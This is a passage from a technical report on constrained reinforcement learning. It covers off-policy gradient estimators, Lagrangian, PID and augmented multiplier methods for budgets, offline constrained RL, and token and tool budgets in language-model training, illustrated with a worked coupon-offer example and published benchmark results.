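In the experiment, the state s and the action a are single numbers. The next state is a − s, and the reward is −s². The logging policy draws actions from a normal distribution with mean 0.8s and standard deviation 0.2, and the target policy uses mean θs. The best value of θ is 1, which gives an expected reward of −1.96 over a horizon of 50.

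They estimated the gradient at θ = 1 from logs of 800 to 6,400 episodes, 100 times for each size. The new estimator had a smaller mean squared error than both step-wise weighting and a version that uses predicted future values with cumulative weights. It still converged when they added noise with a standard deviation of one to either pair of functions that the theory allows to be wrong, or to ∇μ and ∇q together. In a second test, on logs of 200 to 1,600 episodes, 40 gradient steps with the new estimator brought the policy closer to the optimum than the alternatives did.

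This is a fairly mild test of the horizon problem because the two policies are so similar. The squared weight for a whole episode averages about 9 at θ = 1. With the weights of the running example, the average over 50 steps would be about five billion.

### Fitting the gradient backwards

Density ratios can be hard to estimate. Ni, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Estimation of Off-Policy Policy Gradient via Double Fitted Iteration*, object that a ratio is a function over the entire state space, which may be very complicated, whereas the gradient is a single vector. Their method, fitted policy gradient (FPG), needs neither ratios nor propensities. It starts at the last step and runs two regressions at each step back to the first:

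qₜ(s, a) = E[yₜ + Σₐ′ πθ(a′ | sₜ₊₁) qₜ₊₁(sₜ₊₁, a′) | s, a]

∇qₜ(s, a) = E[Σₐ′ πθ(a′ | sₜ₊₁) (∇ log πθ(a′ | sₜ₊₁) qₜ₊₁(sₜ₊₁, a′) + ∇qₜ₊₁(sₜ₊₁, a′)) | s, a]

For returning type 1 customers at λ = 0.1, the month 2 regression gives a penalised reward of 0.5 with an offer and 0.2 without. For an offer in month 1, ∇q with respect to their logit is therefore 0.25 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.075. Without that offer, the customer returns as type 2 and ∇q is zero. Averaging over the month 1 decision gives a gradient of 0.0375.

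FPG is a direct method, so its gradient depends on the regression. If the month 2 regression ignored customer type, it would predict purchase rates of 0.51 with an offer and 0.27 without, and the same gradient would be 0.017. The theory of Ni and colleagues excludes such cases by assuming that the regression can exactly represent the expected next-step value of any function it could fit. Under this assumption, the log has to cover only the directions in the model's feature space, not every state and action. For linear models, they prove an error bound for finite samples and show that, in large samples, no unbiased estimator has a smaller variance.

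With a budget, a separate cost regression also predicts total spending, but without any correction for errors.

Ni and colleagues tested FPG on two small grid worlds, FrozenLake, with 100-step episodes, and CliffWalking. The target policy was near-optimal, and they made the logging policy increasingly random by replacing 0, 10, 30, 50 or 70 per cent of its choices with random ones. With 200 logged episodes at each level, FPG's accuracy fell only slightly as the logging policy became more random, while importance weighting soon stopped giving usable estimates. They also used FPG in ordinary training, where each update drew on episodes from the five latest iterations instead of only the newest 100 episodes.

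## Setting and updating the multiplier

Nobody knows at the start of training which multiplier will bring spending to the budget. The usual procedure adjusts it along with the policy:

1. estimate the current policy's expected cost, Ĉ;
2. raise λ if Ĉ exceeds B and lower it if Ĉ is below B, but never below zero;
3. update the policy using the new λ, and repeat.

With a step size η, the rule is

λ ← max(0, λ + η(Ĉ − B))

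This update is gradient descent on L in λ, because the derivative of L with respect to λ is −(C − B). In the running example, the initial policy has a cost of 0.5 and the budget is 0.6. With λ = 0.1 and η = 0.1, the first update lowers λ to 0.09.

The rule stops changing the multiplier when Ĉ equals B, so any error in Ĉ leads to an error in spending. With a log of 1,000 rows, the standard error of Ĉ for the best policy in the example is 0.047 using importance weights, or 0.013 if the firm knows the price of an offer.

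### Starting value, ceiling and step sizes

*Lagrangian Methods*, a guide to OmniSafe, a software library for constrained reinforcement learning, warns that a large starting value or step size can reduce reward, while small ones can lead to violations. Ding and colleagues start λ at zero in their main proof. With the Starbucks study's starting value of 3.0 and step size of 0.05, λ in the running example would take 87 updates to fall below 0.4, and until then the best policy makes no offers. Those updates can also push the logits far below zero. At a logit of −6 the plain gradient is about 100 times smaller than at zero, so the policy recovers slowly. Starting λ low does less harm when training uses logged data, because the early policies that overspend never make offers to real customers.

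A ceiling keeps λ from growing too large while the policy adjusts, but it must be high enough to enforce the budget. With a ceiling of 0.15 in the example, making offers to everyone would be optimal at every permitted λ, so the policy would keep spending 1. Ding and colleagues set the ceiling at twice the largest possible reward, divided by the unspent budget of some feasible policy. A policy with no offers leaves 0.6 unspent, so the ceiling here would be 2/0.6, or about 3.3. The factor of two is there because their bound on overspending requires a ceiling of at least 2λ*.

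The right step size depends on the units of cost. If a firm switches from counting costs in pounds to counting them in pence, every overspend becomes 100 times larger and the correct multiplier 100 times smaller, so the equivalent step size is 10,000 times smaller. *Lagrangian Methods*, the guide to the SafePO library, shows a starting multiplier of 0.001 and a step size of 0.035 for a cost limit of 25. SafePO divides the penalised signal by 1 + λ, which keeps a large multiplier from producing a huge policy update.

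The policy normally has to learn faster than the multiplier. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) traces the classical convergence argument to a 2005 paper by Borkar, in which λ moves on a much slower timescale than the policy. Fully optimising λ at every step would be a mistake, because the best λ for a fixed policy is zero if the policy is under budget and the ceiling if it is over, as Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. If the policy is also fully optimised against each λ, the firm in the example alternates between making offers to everyone and making offers to nobody. It spends 0.5 on average and earns 0.40, well short of 0.47.

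### Searching over multipliers

Bisection is an alternative to small steps. The program trains a policy at one value of λ, estimates its cost, and then tries a higher or lower value, halving the interval each time. This works because a higher multiplier never leads to a costlier optimal policy. If policy 1 is optimal at λ₁ and policy 2 at a higher λ₂, then

V₁ − λ₁C₁ ≥ V₂ − λ₁C₂

V₂ − λ₂C₂ ≥ V₁ − λ₂C₁

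Adding the two lines gives (λ₂ − λ₁)(C₁ − C₂) ≥ 0, so C₁ is at least C₂.

In the example, ten halvings shrink the interval between 0 and 0.37 to a width of less than 0.0004 around λ* = 0.2. The policy for λ just below 0.2 spends 1, and the policy for λ just above it spends 0.5. Using the first policy for a fifth of customers and the second for the rest spends 0.6. But each trial takes a full training run, and a noisy cost estimate or an unfinished run can send the search into the wrong half.

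BCORLE(λ), a 2021 framework for allocating coupons in online shopping, avoids the repeated runs by training one policy that takes λ as an extra input. The firm can then search for the λ that meets its budget, and search again when the budget changes, without retraining. The firm still needs a reliable estimate of what the policy spends at each λ.

### Why the cost keeps jumping

Suppose the policy responds fully to each multiplier and λ moves in steps of η = 0.1. From λ = 0.195, the example goes through this cycle:

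| λ | Best policy | Cost | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.195 | Offers to everyone | 1 | +0.04 |
| 0.235 | Offers to type 1 only | 0.5 | −0.01 |
| 0.225 | Offers to type 1 only | 0.5 | −0.01 |
| 0.215 | Offers to type 1 only | 0.5 | −0.01 |
| 0.205 | Offers to type 1 only | 0.5 | −0.01 |

The next value of λ is 0.195 again. A smaller η narrows the range of λ but doesn't change the jumps in cost. Averaged over the cycle, the cost still equals the budget of 0.6 exactly, and the reward is 0.47. λ returns to its starting point, so the overspends and underspends must cancel. The last policy is a worse choice than the average because it overspends by 0.4 or leaves 0.1 unspent, depending on when training stops.

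To use the average, the firm can save all five policies and draw one at random for each customer. Drawing once for a whole campaign would give the same expected cost, but one campaign in five would spend 1 per customer. When decisions come in sequence, the firm should draw once per episode instead of averaging the action probabilities. In the two-month example, choosing once per customer between "always offer" and "never offer" with equal chance earns 0.85, while tossing a coin before each possible offer earns 0.80 at the same expected cost of 1.

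Small policy updates remove the sudden jumps but not the oscillation. Suppose almost all type 1 customers already get offers, so only p₂ changes, and each update adds 0.2 − λ to the type 2 logit. With η = 0.1, small deviations of p₂ and λ from 0.2 then oscillate with a period of about 70 updates and do not shrink. Whenever spending returns to the budget, λ is still too high or too low, so spending overshoots.

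#### What the theory guarantees

Ding and colleagues prove convergence for a method that updates the multiplier as above and the policy by natural policy gradient, which rescales the ordinary gradient to account for how strongly each parameter affects the action probabilities. If the policy has one logit per type, each update adds to that logit the policy step size times the gain in penalised reward from making an offer, regardless of how common the type is.

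For T updates with exact gradients and costs, their theorem uses a multiplier step size proportional to 1/√T and bounds both the average shortfall in reward and the average overspend by a constant times 1/√T. In the running example, the bounds are 7/√T for the shortfall and 5.7/√T for the overspend. Over 10,000 updates, the policies therefore average at most 0.07 below the best reward and at most 0.057 over budget. Lowering the shortfall bound to 0.01 takes 490,000 updates. These bounds don't depend on the number of states or actions. For ordinary policy gradients, Ding and colleagues obtain only the slower rate of 1/T^(1/4), with a constant that grows with the number of states and actions.

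The overspend in this theorem is an average, so policies under budget offset those over it. The five-step cycle would satisfy the theorem's bound perfectly, so the theorem does not guarantee that the last policy is feasible. When gradients are estimated from fresh episodes, the number of episodes required grows as the inverse fourth power of the permitted error, so halving the error takes 16 times as many episodes.

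Getting the last policy to converge usually requires changing the objective. A common change is to add a small reward for randomness, measured by the entropy of the action probabilities. With an entropy weight of 0.05 in the example, the optimal offer probabilities change smoothly with λ. At λ ≈ 0.25, the policy makes offers to 95 per cent of type 1 and 25 per cent of type 2. It spends 0.6 and earns 0.465, so the firm gives up about 0.005 in reward to have a single stable policy.

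Yu and colleagues prove last-policy convergence for such a problem when each state has its own action probabilities. Their method, SDLA, chooses the multiplier λ by minimising a smooth function on a fixed batch of episodes. The multiplier becomes positive when the average cost plus a second average, weighted towards episodes with high penalised reward, exceeds the budget. If every episode cost the same, the penalty would start once that cost passed half the budget. Convergence requires λ to respond weakly enough to changes in the policy. Even then, the limit is the true constrained optimum only if one setting equals λ* divided by the weighted average cost, which a user can't calculate without knowing λ*.

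### Augmented Lagrangians

An augmented Lagrangian adds a quadratic penalty, so that the price rises as soon as the policy overspends. Writing [z]₊ for the larger of z and zero, the policy maximises

V − ([λ + ρ(C − B)]₊² − λ²) / (2ρ)

where ρ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient is

∇V − [λ + ρ(C − B)]₊ ∇C

The policy therefore faces an effective multiplier of λ + ρ(C − B), and after each policy update this becomes the new λ.

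Suppose the example starts from λ = 0 with ρ = 1. The best policy then makes offers to all of type 1 and 60 per cent of type 2, which costs 0.8. The new multiplier is 0 + 0.2 = 0.2. With this multiplier, the unique best policy spends exactly 0.6, because any further offer to type 2 would add more to the penalty than to the reward. The augmented term has removed the tie that caused the jumps.

Noise is a bigger problem here than with the plain rule. With 100 logged rows, the weighted cost estimate for the initial policy has a standard error of 0.08, and with ρ = 1 all of that error enters the effective multiplier. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Residual-Controlled Multiplier Learning for Stochastic Constrained Decision-Making*, use the effective multiplier for the policy but move the stored λ only part of the way towards it. This made the multiplier more stable in tests on optimisation,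 allocation and ranking, none of which involved reinforcement learning.

The product [λ + ρ(Ĉ − B)]₊ ∇Ĉ is also biased if both estimates come from the same rows, because rows with large weights raise the cost estimate and its gradient together. At the initial policy with λ = 0.3 and ρ = 1, the true gradient for type 1 is 0.025, but the weighted estimate averages about 0.0225 with batches of 100 rows. Estimating Ĉ from a separate batch removes this bias, as long as the effective multiplier stays positive.

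Some methods apply the quadratic penalty to each action instead of to the policy's average cost. Li, Kim and Herbert (2026), in *Constrained Flow Policy Updates*, do this for robots whose best actions fall into separate clusters. Their method kept mean final cost within budget on all seven simulated tasks they tried. This version would not stop the jumps in the running example. Every offer costs 1, so each incurs the same fixed penalty, and the best policy still makes offers to all of type 2 or none. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, learn a separate multiplier for every state, which a single average budget does not need.

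### PID control and its successors

Engineers have long dealt with similar oscillations in thermostats and motors. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, observed that the plain rule is a form of integral control, since λ is a running total of past overspending. They added two terms from the standard PID controller. The proportional term responds to the current overspend and the derivative term to how fast the cost is changing:

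λ = [K_P × current overspend + K_I × accumulated overspend + K_D × latest rise in cost]₊

In the 70-update cycle above, setting K_I = 0.1 reproduces the plain rule. Adding K_P = 1 shrinks each cycle to about 4 per cent of the size of the previous one.

Stooke and colleagues reported the best results to date on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. Later evidence is mixed. Two years afterwards, *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between PID and the plain rule, even after a lot of tuning.

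Spoor and colleagues ran the largest comparison, with 2,480 training runs on eight simulated tasks. They first trained policies at 25 fixed multipliers per task to map the trade-off between reward and cost. Then they compared the plain rule, a PID rule and the best fixed multiplier at two cost limits per task, with ten runs each. No rule was consistently best. The plain rule kept mean cost within the limit in 12 of the 16 settings, and the other two each did so in nine. They tried only one set of PID gains, with the derivative gain set to zero, so the comparison was not a full test of PID.

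Individual runs varied widely. On one running task with a limit of 400, the best fixed multiplier gave a mean cost of 284 with a standard deviation of 428. Jumps like those in the report's running example could cause this spread, but so could ordinary differences between training runs.

In Yu and colleagues' comparison on HASARD, a benchmark in which the agent sees only camera images, PID earned more reward than the plain rule in all 18 settings. PID met the cost limit in nine settings and exceeded it by at most 5 per cent in the rest. The plain rule met the limit in three settings, and SDLA met it in all 18.

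#### Active disturbance rejection

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a more recent controller, active disturbance rejection control. The controller sets a cost target that starts at the current cost and falls smoothly to the final limit. It also estimates how much of the change in cost comes from influences other than the multiplier, and corrects for them.

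Once the target has settled, the update has the same form as a PID rule. It differs from ordinary PID in having a moving target and a formula for choosing the gains. Both changes helped in a test on one task. With both, 33 per cent of training updates were over the limit, compared with 65 per cent without the moving target and 79 per cent with ordinary PID.

The table shows that share for four standard training algorithms on two simulated tasks.

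| Algorithm and task | Plain rule | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, CarPush | 68% | 62% | 42% |
| PPO, RacecarGoal | 81% | 72% | 47% |
| TRPO, CarPush | 55% | 45% | 29% |
| TRPO, RacecarGoal | 64% | 49% | 34% |
| DDPG, CarPush | 66% | 52% | 47% |
| DDPG, RacecarGoal | 71% | 72% | 68% |
| TD3, CarPush | 81% | 70% | 41% |
| TD3, RacecarGoal | 75% | 73% | 71% |

The paper's headline results are reductions of up to 74 per cent in the violation rate and up to 89 per cent in the size of violations, but DDPG and TD3 gained little on RacecarGoal.

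SDLA reduced the violation rate from 38.7 to 6.7 per cent on one simulated running task and from 41.7 to 13.0 per cent on another. Its multiplier changed about ten times as much per update as the plain rule's, so a steadier multiplier can't explain the improvement. Part of the gain came from penalising early, since a variant with a fixed threshold at half the budget had a violation rate of 24.8 per cent on the first task.

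All these PID, ADRC and SDLA results come from online simulators, where the program can run each new policy and measure its cost. Most also include violations during training. Those violations matter for a robot learning in a real building, but a firm training on a log only needs the policy it deploys to stay within budget. Averaging or mixing saved policies may work as well for the firm as a faster controller.

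### When the log does not cover the policies along the way

None of these controllers addresses the harder problem of a firm that has only logged data. Each update of λ requires the current policy's cost, and training passes through many policies that may differ greatly from the logging policy.

Suppose the offers are vouchers whose cost the firm learns only afterwards, the budget is 0.5, and the firm has never sent a voucher to a type 2 customer. The log covers the best policy, which sends vouchers only to type 1 customers. But if training reaches a policy that sends vouchers to everyone, the importance-weighted estimate of its cost is 0.5, while the true cost is 1. Because the estimate equals the budget, the multiplier doesn't change. This problem doesn't arise for single decisions whose costs are known in advance.

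Ko, Tewari and Hong (2025), in *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage*, propose a method called PDOCRL that never evaluates these intermediate policies. Alongside the policy, it learns a weight w(s, a) for each state and action in the log. These weights do not have to match the current policy. The algorithm picks them from a class of functions that must include the density ratio of the best policy. In the notation used here, λ responds to

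(1/n) Σᵢ w(sᵢ, aᵢ) cᵢ − B

which the program can always compute, because it uses only logged rows. A further function, Q, penalises any mismatch between the weights and the visits that the policy would actually make.

With a single budget, PDOCRL always sets λ to either zero or its ceiling. Averaging still works because the policy and the weights change gradually. PDOCRL returns a policy drawn at random from all its iterations, so a firm that wants the average cost should draw a new policy for each episode.

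#### Assumptions and results

The guarantee requires some policy to be strictly within budget. It also requires the log to cover an optimal policy, meaning that this policy takes any action in any state at most C* times as often as the log does, for a known C*. In the running example C* is 5, because offers to type 1 make up half of the best policy's decisions and a tenth of the log. With high probability, the shortfall in reward and the overspend are then both at most a multiple of C*/√n, apart from logarithmic factors, so four times as much data roughly halves the bound.

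Requiring the data to cover a single policy is much less demanding than requiring them to cover every policy reached during learning. The requirement on the model is still strong, because the functions available for Q must be able to represent the future rewards and costs of every policy in the class. Ko and colleagues show that weaker conditions can fail, since the equations can have a solution whose policy is not optimal even if the model can represent the best policy, its visit frequencies and the optimal values at every multiplier.

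PDOCRL was trained on logs for eight simulated robot tasks, and the resulting policies were scored in the simulator under three cost limits, with three runs for each. Of the eight methods compared, only PDOCRL had an average cost within the limit on every task. BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag, which add a multiplier to existing methods for learning from logs, had average costs of 3.1 and 3.8 times the limit.

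PDOCRL also had the lowest average reward of the eight, 0.30 on a scale where 0 and 1 are roughly the worst and best in the data. Its cost averaged only 30 per cent of the limit, and on three of the tasks its reward was close to zero or negative. BC-Safe, a simple method that imitates only the safe episodes in the log, had an average reward of 0.52 and an average cost of 82 per cent of the limit, but it exceeded the limit on at least one task.

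## Training language models under token and tool budgets

In language model training, the context is a prompt, the action is a whole answer, and the reward is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The cost is the number of tokens, the word fragments that a model generates one at a time. For an agent, which works over several turns, the cost can also be the number of tool calls or turns. Developers can usually sample new answers from each version of the model and count their tokens, so gaps in logged data matter much less.

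Sampling is slow, so developers usually make several parameter updates on each batch of answers. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) gives the example of four updates per batch. After the first update, the answers come from a slightly older policy, and each token's importance weight is the ratio of its new probability to its old one.

The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It samples G answers to each prompt and gives each one an advantage,

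Aᵢ = (yᵢ − ȳ) / σ

where yᵢ is the answer's penalised reward, and ȳ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the penalised rewards in the group. The advantage then multiplies the score of every token in the answer.

### An average token budget

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, train models to solve mathematics problems within an average of B tokens per answer. They chose an average so that hard problems could use more tokens than easy ones. After each batch with average length L̄, the multiplier changes by

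λ ← λ + η(L̄/B − 1)

and stays between zero and a ceiling of B/(L_max − B), where L_max is the longest answer allowed. The ceiling ensures that a correct answer of any length scores at least as well as a wrong answer within the budget. With B = 2,000 and L_max = 4,000, it is 1.

The standard Lagrangian penalty for an answer is λ(L/B − 1), where L is the answer's length and B is the token budget. When Liu and colleagues tried this on a small mathematics model with a budget of 550 tokens, answers shrank to fewer than ten tokens and accuracy during training fell from 40 to 8 per cent. They point out that whenever λ is positive, this linear penalty rewards shortening every answer, including those already within budget. This incentive is correct at the right λ, but λ is wrong for much of training, and a model can probably learn to stop early faster than it can learn to reason concisely. The model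 later recovered, and its final accuracy and answer length were close to LACONIC's.

LACONIC's policy step replaces the linear cost with a clipped one, max(L/B − 1, 0), so answers within the budget incur no penalty. The multiplier update still uses the linear cost.

#### Why the two steps no longer share a Lagrangian

Let C_lin and C_clip be the expected linear and clipped costs. The policy step follows ∇V − λ∇C_clip, while C_lin determines whether λ rises or falls. No single function of θ and λ gives both steps. Such a function would have gradient ∇V − λ∇C_clip in θ and derivative −C_lin in λ. Its mixed derivatives would then be −∇C_clip and −∇C_lin, which would have to be equal because the order of differentiation does not matter. They differ because C_clip exceeds C_lin by the average unused allowance on short answers, divided by B, and training changes that amount.

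If both steps used the clipped cost, they would again share a single Lagrangian, but λ could then never fall, and the constraint would forbid every answer longer than B.

The mismatch can cost reward. Let π* be the best policy within the average budget, and suppose training settles at a feasible policy π♯ with multiplier λ♯. Since π♯ maximises V − λ♯C_clip,

V(π♯) − λ♯C_clip(π♯) ≥ V(π*) − λ♯C_clip(π*)

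The clipped cost is never negative, so

V(π*) − V(π♯) ≤ λ♯C_clip(π*)

The loss is zero if the best policy never writes an answer longer than B. Liu and colleagues also show that the right-hand side is at most B/L_max when rewards are 0 or 1. In their main experiment, B = 2,000 and the limit is 4,000 tokens, so the worst case is a loss of 50 percentage points of accuracy, which is too large for the bound to be reassuring.

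A small example comes close to its bound. Half the questions are easy and half are hard, and the budget is 1,000 tokens.

| Question | Shorter answer | Longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 200 tokens, 90% correct | 1,000 tokens, 92% correct |
| Hard | 1,000 tokens, 20% correct | 1,800 tokens, 60% correct |

The best policy gives short answers to easy questions and long answers to hard ones, averaging 1,000 tokens and 75 per cent accuracy. With the linear cost, any λ between 0.025 and 0.5 leads to this policy. With the clipped cost, the extra 800 tokens on easy questions add no penalty, so the model uses them. The average then exceeds the budget until λ passes 0.5, when the penalty for long answers to hard questions outweighs the gain in accuracy. Accuracy is then 56 per cent, which is 19 points below the best policy and within the 20-point bound on the loss.

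LACONIC's formula can also set the ceiling too low to enforce the budget. If L_max were 4,000 in this example, the ceiling would be 1/3 and answers would keep averaging 1,400 tokens. The convergence proof assumes this case does not occur.

#### Accuracy and length

Liu and colleagues trained DeepScaleR-1.5B, a small reasoning model, with B = 2,000 and tested it on four mathematics benchmarks. Two alternative methods, L1-Max and Efficient-Reasoning, build length into the reward. Another, ThinkPrune, lowers the length limit in stages.

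| Model | Average accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 51.1% | 5,176 |
| GRPO without a length cost | 48.4% | 3,484 |
| L1-Max | 45.4% | 2,231 |
| Efficient-Reasoning | 47.2% | 3,277 |
| ThinkPrune | 49.7% | 2,819 |
| LACONIC | 50.3% | 2,462 |

LACONIC cut the original answer length by 52 per cent. Part of that reduction probably came from the 4,000-token limit during training, since GRPO with the same limit also shortened answers considerably. LACONIC's answers were 29 per cent shorter than GRPO's and slightly more accurate. On the larger Qwen3-8B, LACONIC with a budget of 1,000 tokens gave answers 46 per cent shorter than GRPO's, but accuracy was 2.8 points lower.

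The average of 2,462 tokens is 23 per cent over the budget. The budget applied to the training problems, where answers were cut off at 4,000 tokens, but the tests allowed 32,000. Answers averaged 1,556 tokens on the MATH benchmark and 3,976 on harder problems from the AIME competition. A second model, trained with B = 1,500, averaged 2,914 tokens in the tests, almost twice its budget.

Adjusting λ worked better than fixing it. With B = 1,000, LACONIC reached 47.1 per cent accuracy with 1,643 tokens. A fixed λ of 0.01 gave 45.6 per cent with 2,897 tokens, and 0.05 gave 41.5 per cent with 1,528.

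### A floor on accuracy instead

*Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reverses the problem and minimises length while keeping accuracy above a set minimum. Its method, PALU, gives each question its own length limit and replaces the multiplier with a two-case rule. If at least 80 per cent of the previous answers to a question were correct, PALU lowers that question's limit by the gap between the longest correct answer and the median one. Otherwise it resets the limit to 16,000 tokens.

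PALU uses the success rates from the previous pass through the data, without importance weights. Gao and colleagues expect these rates to be slightly too low, since models usually improve with training. The rates could instead be too high just after a large cut in the limit. They are also noisy, because each comes from only eight answers. A question with a true success rate of 70 per cent passes the test about a quarter of the time.

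Across five benchmarks, PALU shortened a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average answer from 10,280 to 3,537 tokens and raised its accuracy from 48.6 to 56.2 per cent. The comparison does not include a model trained the same way with a constant 16,000-token limit, so it is unclear how much of the accuracy gain came from PALU rather than ordinary training.

### Agents with several possible budgets

A user may give an agent 10 steps for one task and 30 for another. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) trained agents to adapt to the stated budget. The prompt gives the total, and after every turn the environment reports how much is left. They trained Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters on AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate simulated apps, and on BabyAI, a grid world. The AppWorld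 budgets limited tokens, tool calls or steps, and the BabyAI budgets limited turns. They trained each agent on one resource with six different budgets.

A single constraint on the average overspend rate would let an agent break tight budgets and make up for it on generous ones. If 30 per cent of attempts exceeded the tightest of six equally common budgets and none exceeded the others, the overall rate would be only 5 per cent. Lamb and colleagues therefore set a separate limit for each budget b:

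P(cost > b | budget b) ≤ 0.05

Each budget has its own multiplier, which rises when more than 5 per cent of the attempts at that budget exceed it. The Rate objective gives an attempt its task reward, minus a penalty Λ_b if it exceeds the budget. The penalty is the multiplier divided by the probability of sampling that budget, so with six equally common budgets it is six times the multiplier. Rate caps the penalty at 1 so that a successful attempt that exceeds its budget never scores below a failed attempt that stays within it. Once the penalty reaches this cap, the share of attempts that exceed the budget can stay above 5 per cent.

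Rate's penalty also has no effect when all eight attempts at a task exceed the budget, because each attempt receives the same penalty and subtracting the group mean cancels it. A second objective, Dual, adds a penalty for the size of the overrun, which still separates small overruns from large ones.

The comparison covers eleven objectives, including one that rewards only task success. The table shows how often each of the other ten had the highest rate of success within budget, and its average gap to the best objective at each budget. R is the task reward.

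| Objective | Score for an attempt | Share of budgets where it was best | Average gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual | R minus a learned price and a penalty for size | 10.8% | 2.9 |
| Gate | R within budget, 0 over it | 12.4% | 3.3 |
| Linear-Cost | R minus a cost from the first action | 11.6% | 3.8 |
| Sigmoid-Gate | R minus a smooth penalty beyond the budget | 20.1% | 3.8 |
| Sigmoid | R minus a smooth penalty that starts earlier | 14.0% | 4.3 |
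| Exp-Mag | R, shrinking exponentially beyond the budget | 7.8% | 4.3 |
| Gate-Neg | R within budget, −1 over it | 16.1% | 6.0 |
| Rate | R minus a learned price for overspending | 3.1% | 7.5 |
| Trunc | R, with a cut-off at the budget | 6.6% | 7.6 |
| Linear-Mag | R minus a linear penalty beyond the budget | 3.1% | 14.0 |

Rate, the plain Lagrangian method, ranked eighth of the ten, partly because the measure was success within budget. Gate maximises exactly that, while Rate maximises all success, including success over budget, as long as overspending is rare enough. Dual's lead over Gate is too small to mean much, because most comparisons used one training run. When Lamb and colleagues repeated Linear-Mag with other random seeds in one setting, its results differed by about ten points at intermediate budgets.

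Gate-Neg generally stayed within budget most often, but succeeded less often. Letting attempts run over budget during training seems to help, since Gate did much better than Trunc. Several agents learned to save steps by combining tool calls. With a budget of ten steps, the 9-billion-parameter agents trained with Gate, Sigmoid-Gate and Dual made about 1.9 calls per step, compared with about one for the agent trained only on success.

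### What common training recipes do to the gradient

The multiplier updates above use the average length or overspend rate of fresh samples, so an error in the policy gradient does not bias them directly. Spending on the training prompts can still match the budget if λ settles between zero and its ceiling. The usual harm from a biased gradient is therefore lower reward for the same spending.

#### Subtracting the group mean

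The group mean includes each answer's own reward, so using it as the baseline shrinks the expected gradient to 1 − 1/G of its true value, where G is the number of answers per prompt. This factor is the same for every prompt and for both reward and cost, so it doesn't change the gradient's direction or the penalty per token. Bay and Yearick (2026) point out in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that a higher learning rate can compensate for it. With eight answers per prompt, the rate needs to be about 14 per cent higher.

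#### Dividing by the standard deviation

Dividing by σ gives prompts different weights. Suppose rewards are 0 or 1, without a cost, and let p be the success rate on a prompt. Bay and Yearick explain that in large groups the division multiplies the prompt's gradient by 1/√(p(1 − p)), so very easy and very hard prompts get more weight.

Suppose half the prompts have a success rate of 50 per cent and half have 5 per cent. A small change to the model would raise the first rate by 1 point and lower the second by 0.9, so average accuracy would rise by 0.05 points. With groups of eight, GRPO multiplies the gain by about 1.86 and the loss by about 2.47. The weighted loss of 2.23 is larger than the weighted gain of 1.86, so training moves the model in the opposite direction and lowers average accuracy.

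With a token cost, dividing by the group's standard deviation can also give a tiny multiplier a large effect. Suppose four answers to a prompt are all correct and exceed a 1,000-token budget by 100, 200, 300 and 400 tokens. If the cost is the excess as a fraction of the budget, λ = 0.01 gives penalised rewards of 0.999, 0.998, 0.997 and 0.996. The division turns these into advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, and any other positive λ would give the same advantages. In a group with two correct and two wrong answers and no cost, the advantages are only 1 and −1.

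Bay and Yearick calculate from recorded success rates for 215,608 mathematics problems that 44 per cent of groups of eight answers would be all correct or all wrong. Without a cost, such groups contribute nothing to the gradient. With the linear length cost, they push the model towards shorter answers at full strength for any positive λ, provided the lengths differ. This may help explain the collapse that Liu and colleagues saw. The clipped cost limits the problem to groups with at least one answer over budget.

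Girgis and colleagues propose standardising reward and cost separately, which makes the push in such groups proportional to λ again. They tested this on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where the objective was to keep answers short and correctness was one of the constraints. On a 7-billion-parameter model, separate standardisation gave 88.7 per cent accuracy with 257 tokens, while standardising the combined signal gave 73.1 per cent with 120 tokens. Accuracy was also five to seven points higher with separate standardisation on two smaller models. In a grid world that allowed violations in 1 per cent of cases, standardising the combined signal drove violations almost to zero even though its multipliers were small, consistent with the four-answer example.

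Opinions differ on whether to divide at all. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) defends the division as an automatic adjustment of the step size, while *RAGEN-2* (2026) shows that it amplifies noise on prompts where rewards vary little. Lamb and colleagues leave it out, and they also drop GRPO's division of each answer's contribution by its length. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that dividing by length gives long wrong answers a smaller penalty per token. If two wrong answers have the same advantage, one of 4,000 tokens gets a quarter of the per-token penalty of one of 1,000 tokens, which works against a token budget.

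#### Clipping the ratio

GRPO takes its clipping rule from the earlier proximal policy optimisation (PPO) algorithm. With a typical clip width of 0.2, a token stops contributing to the gradient once its probability rises above 1.2 times its old value if its advantage is positive, or falls below 0.8 times that value if its advantage is negative. *Rethinking Policy Diversity in Ensemble Policy Gradient in Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the resulting bias is the average contribution of the samples that clipping removes.

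A language model shares parameters between prompts, so when clipping removes some tokens from the gradient, it can change the direction of the update as well as its size. If each prompt had its own parameters, clipping would mainly limit how far the policy moves on one batch.

Even without clipping, these ratios would not fully correct the gradient. Each ratio corrects for only one token, but the older policy also generated the text before that token, as *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) notes. This is the same current-weight shortcut used for sequential decisions, though here the two policies are usually close.

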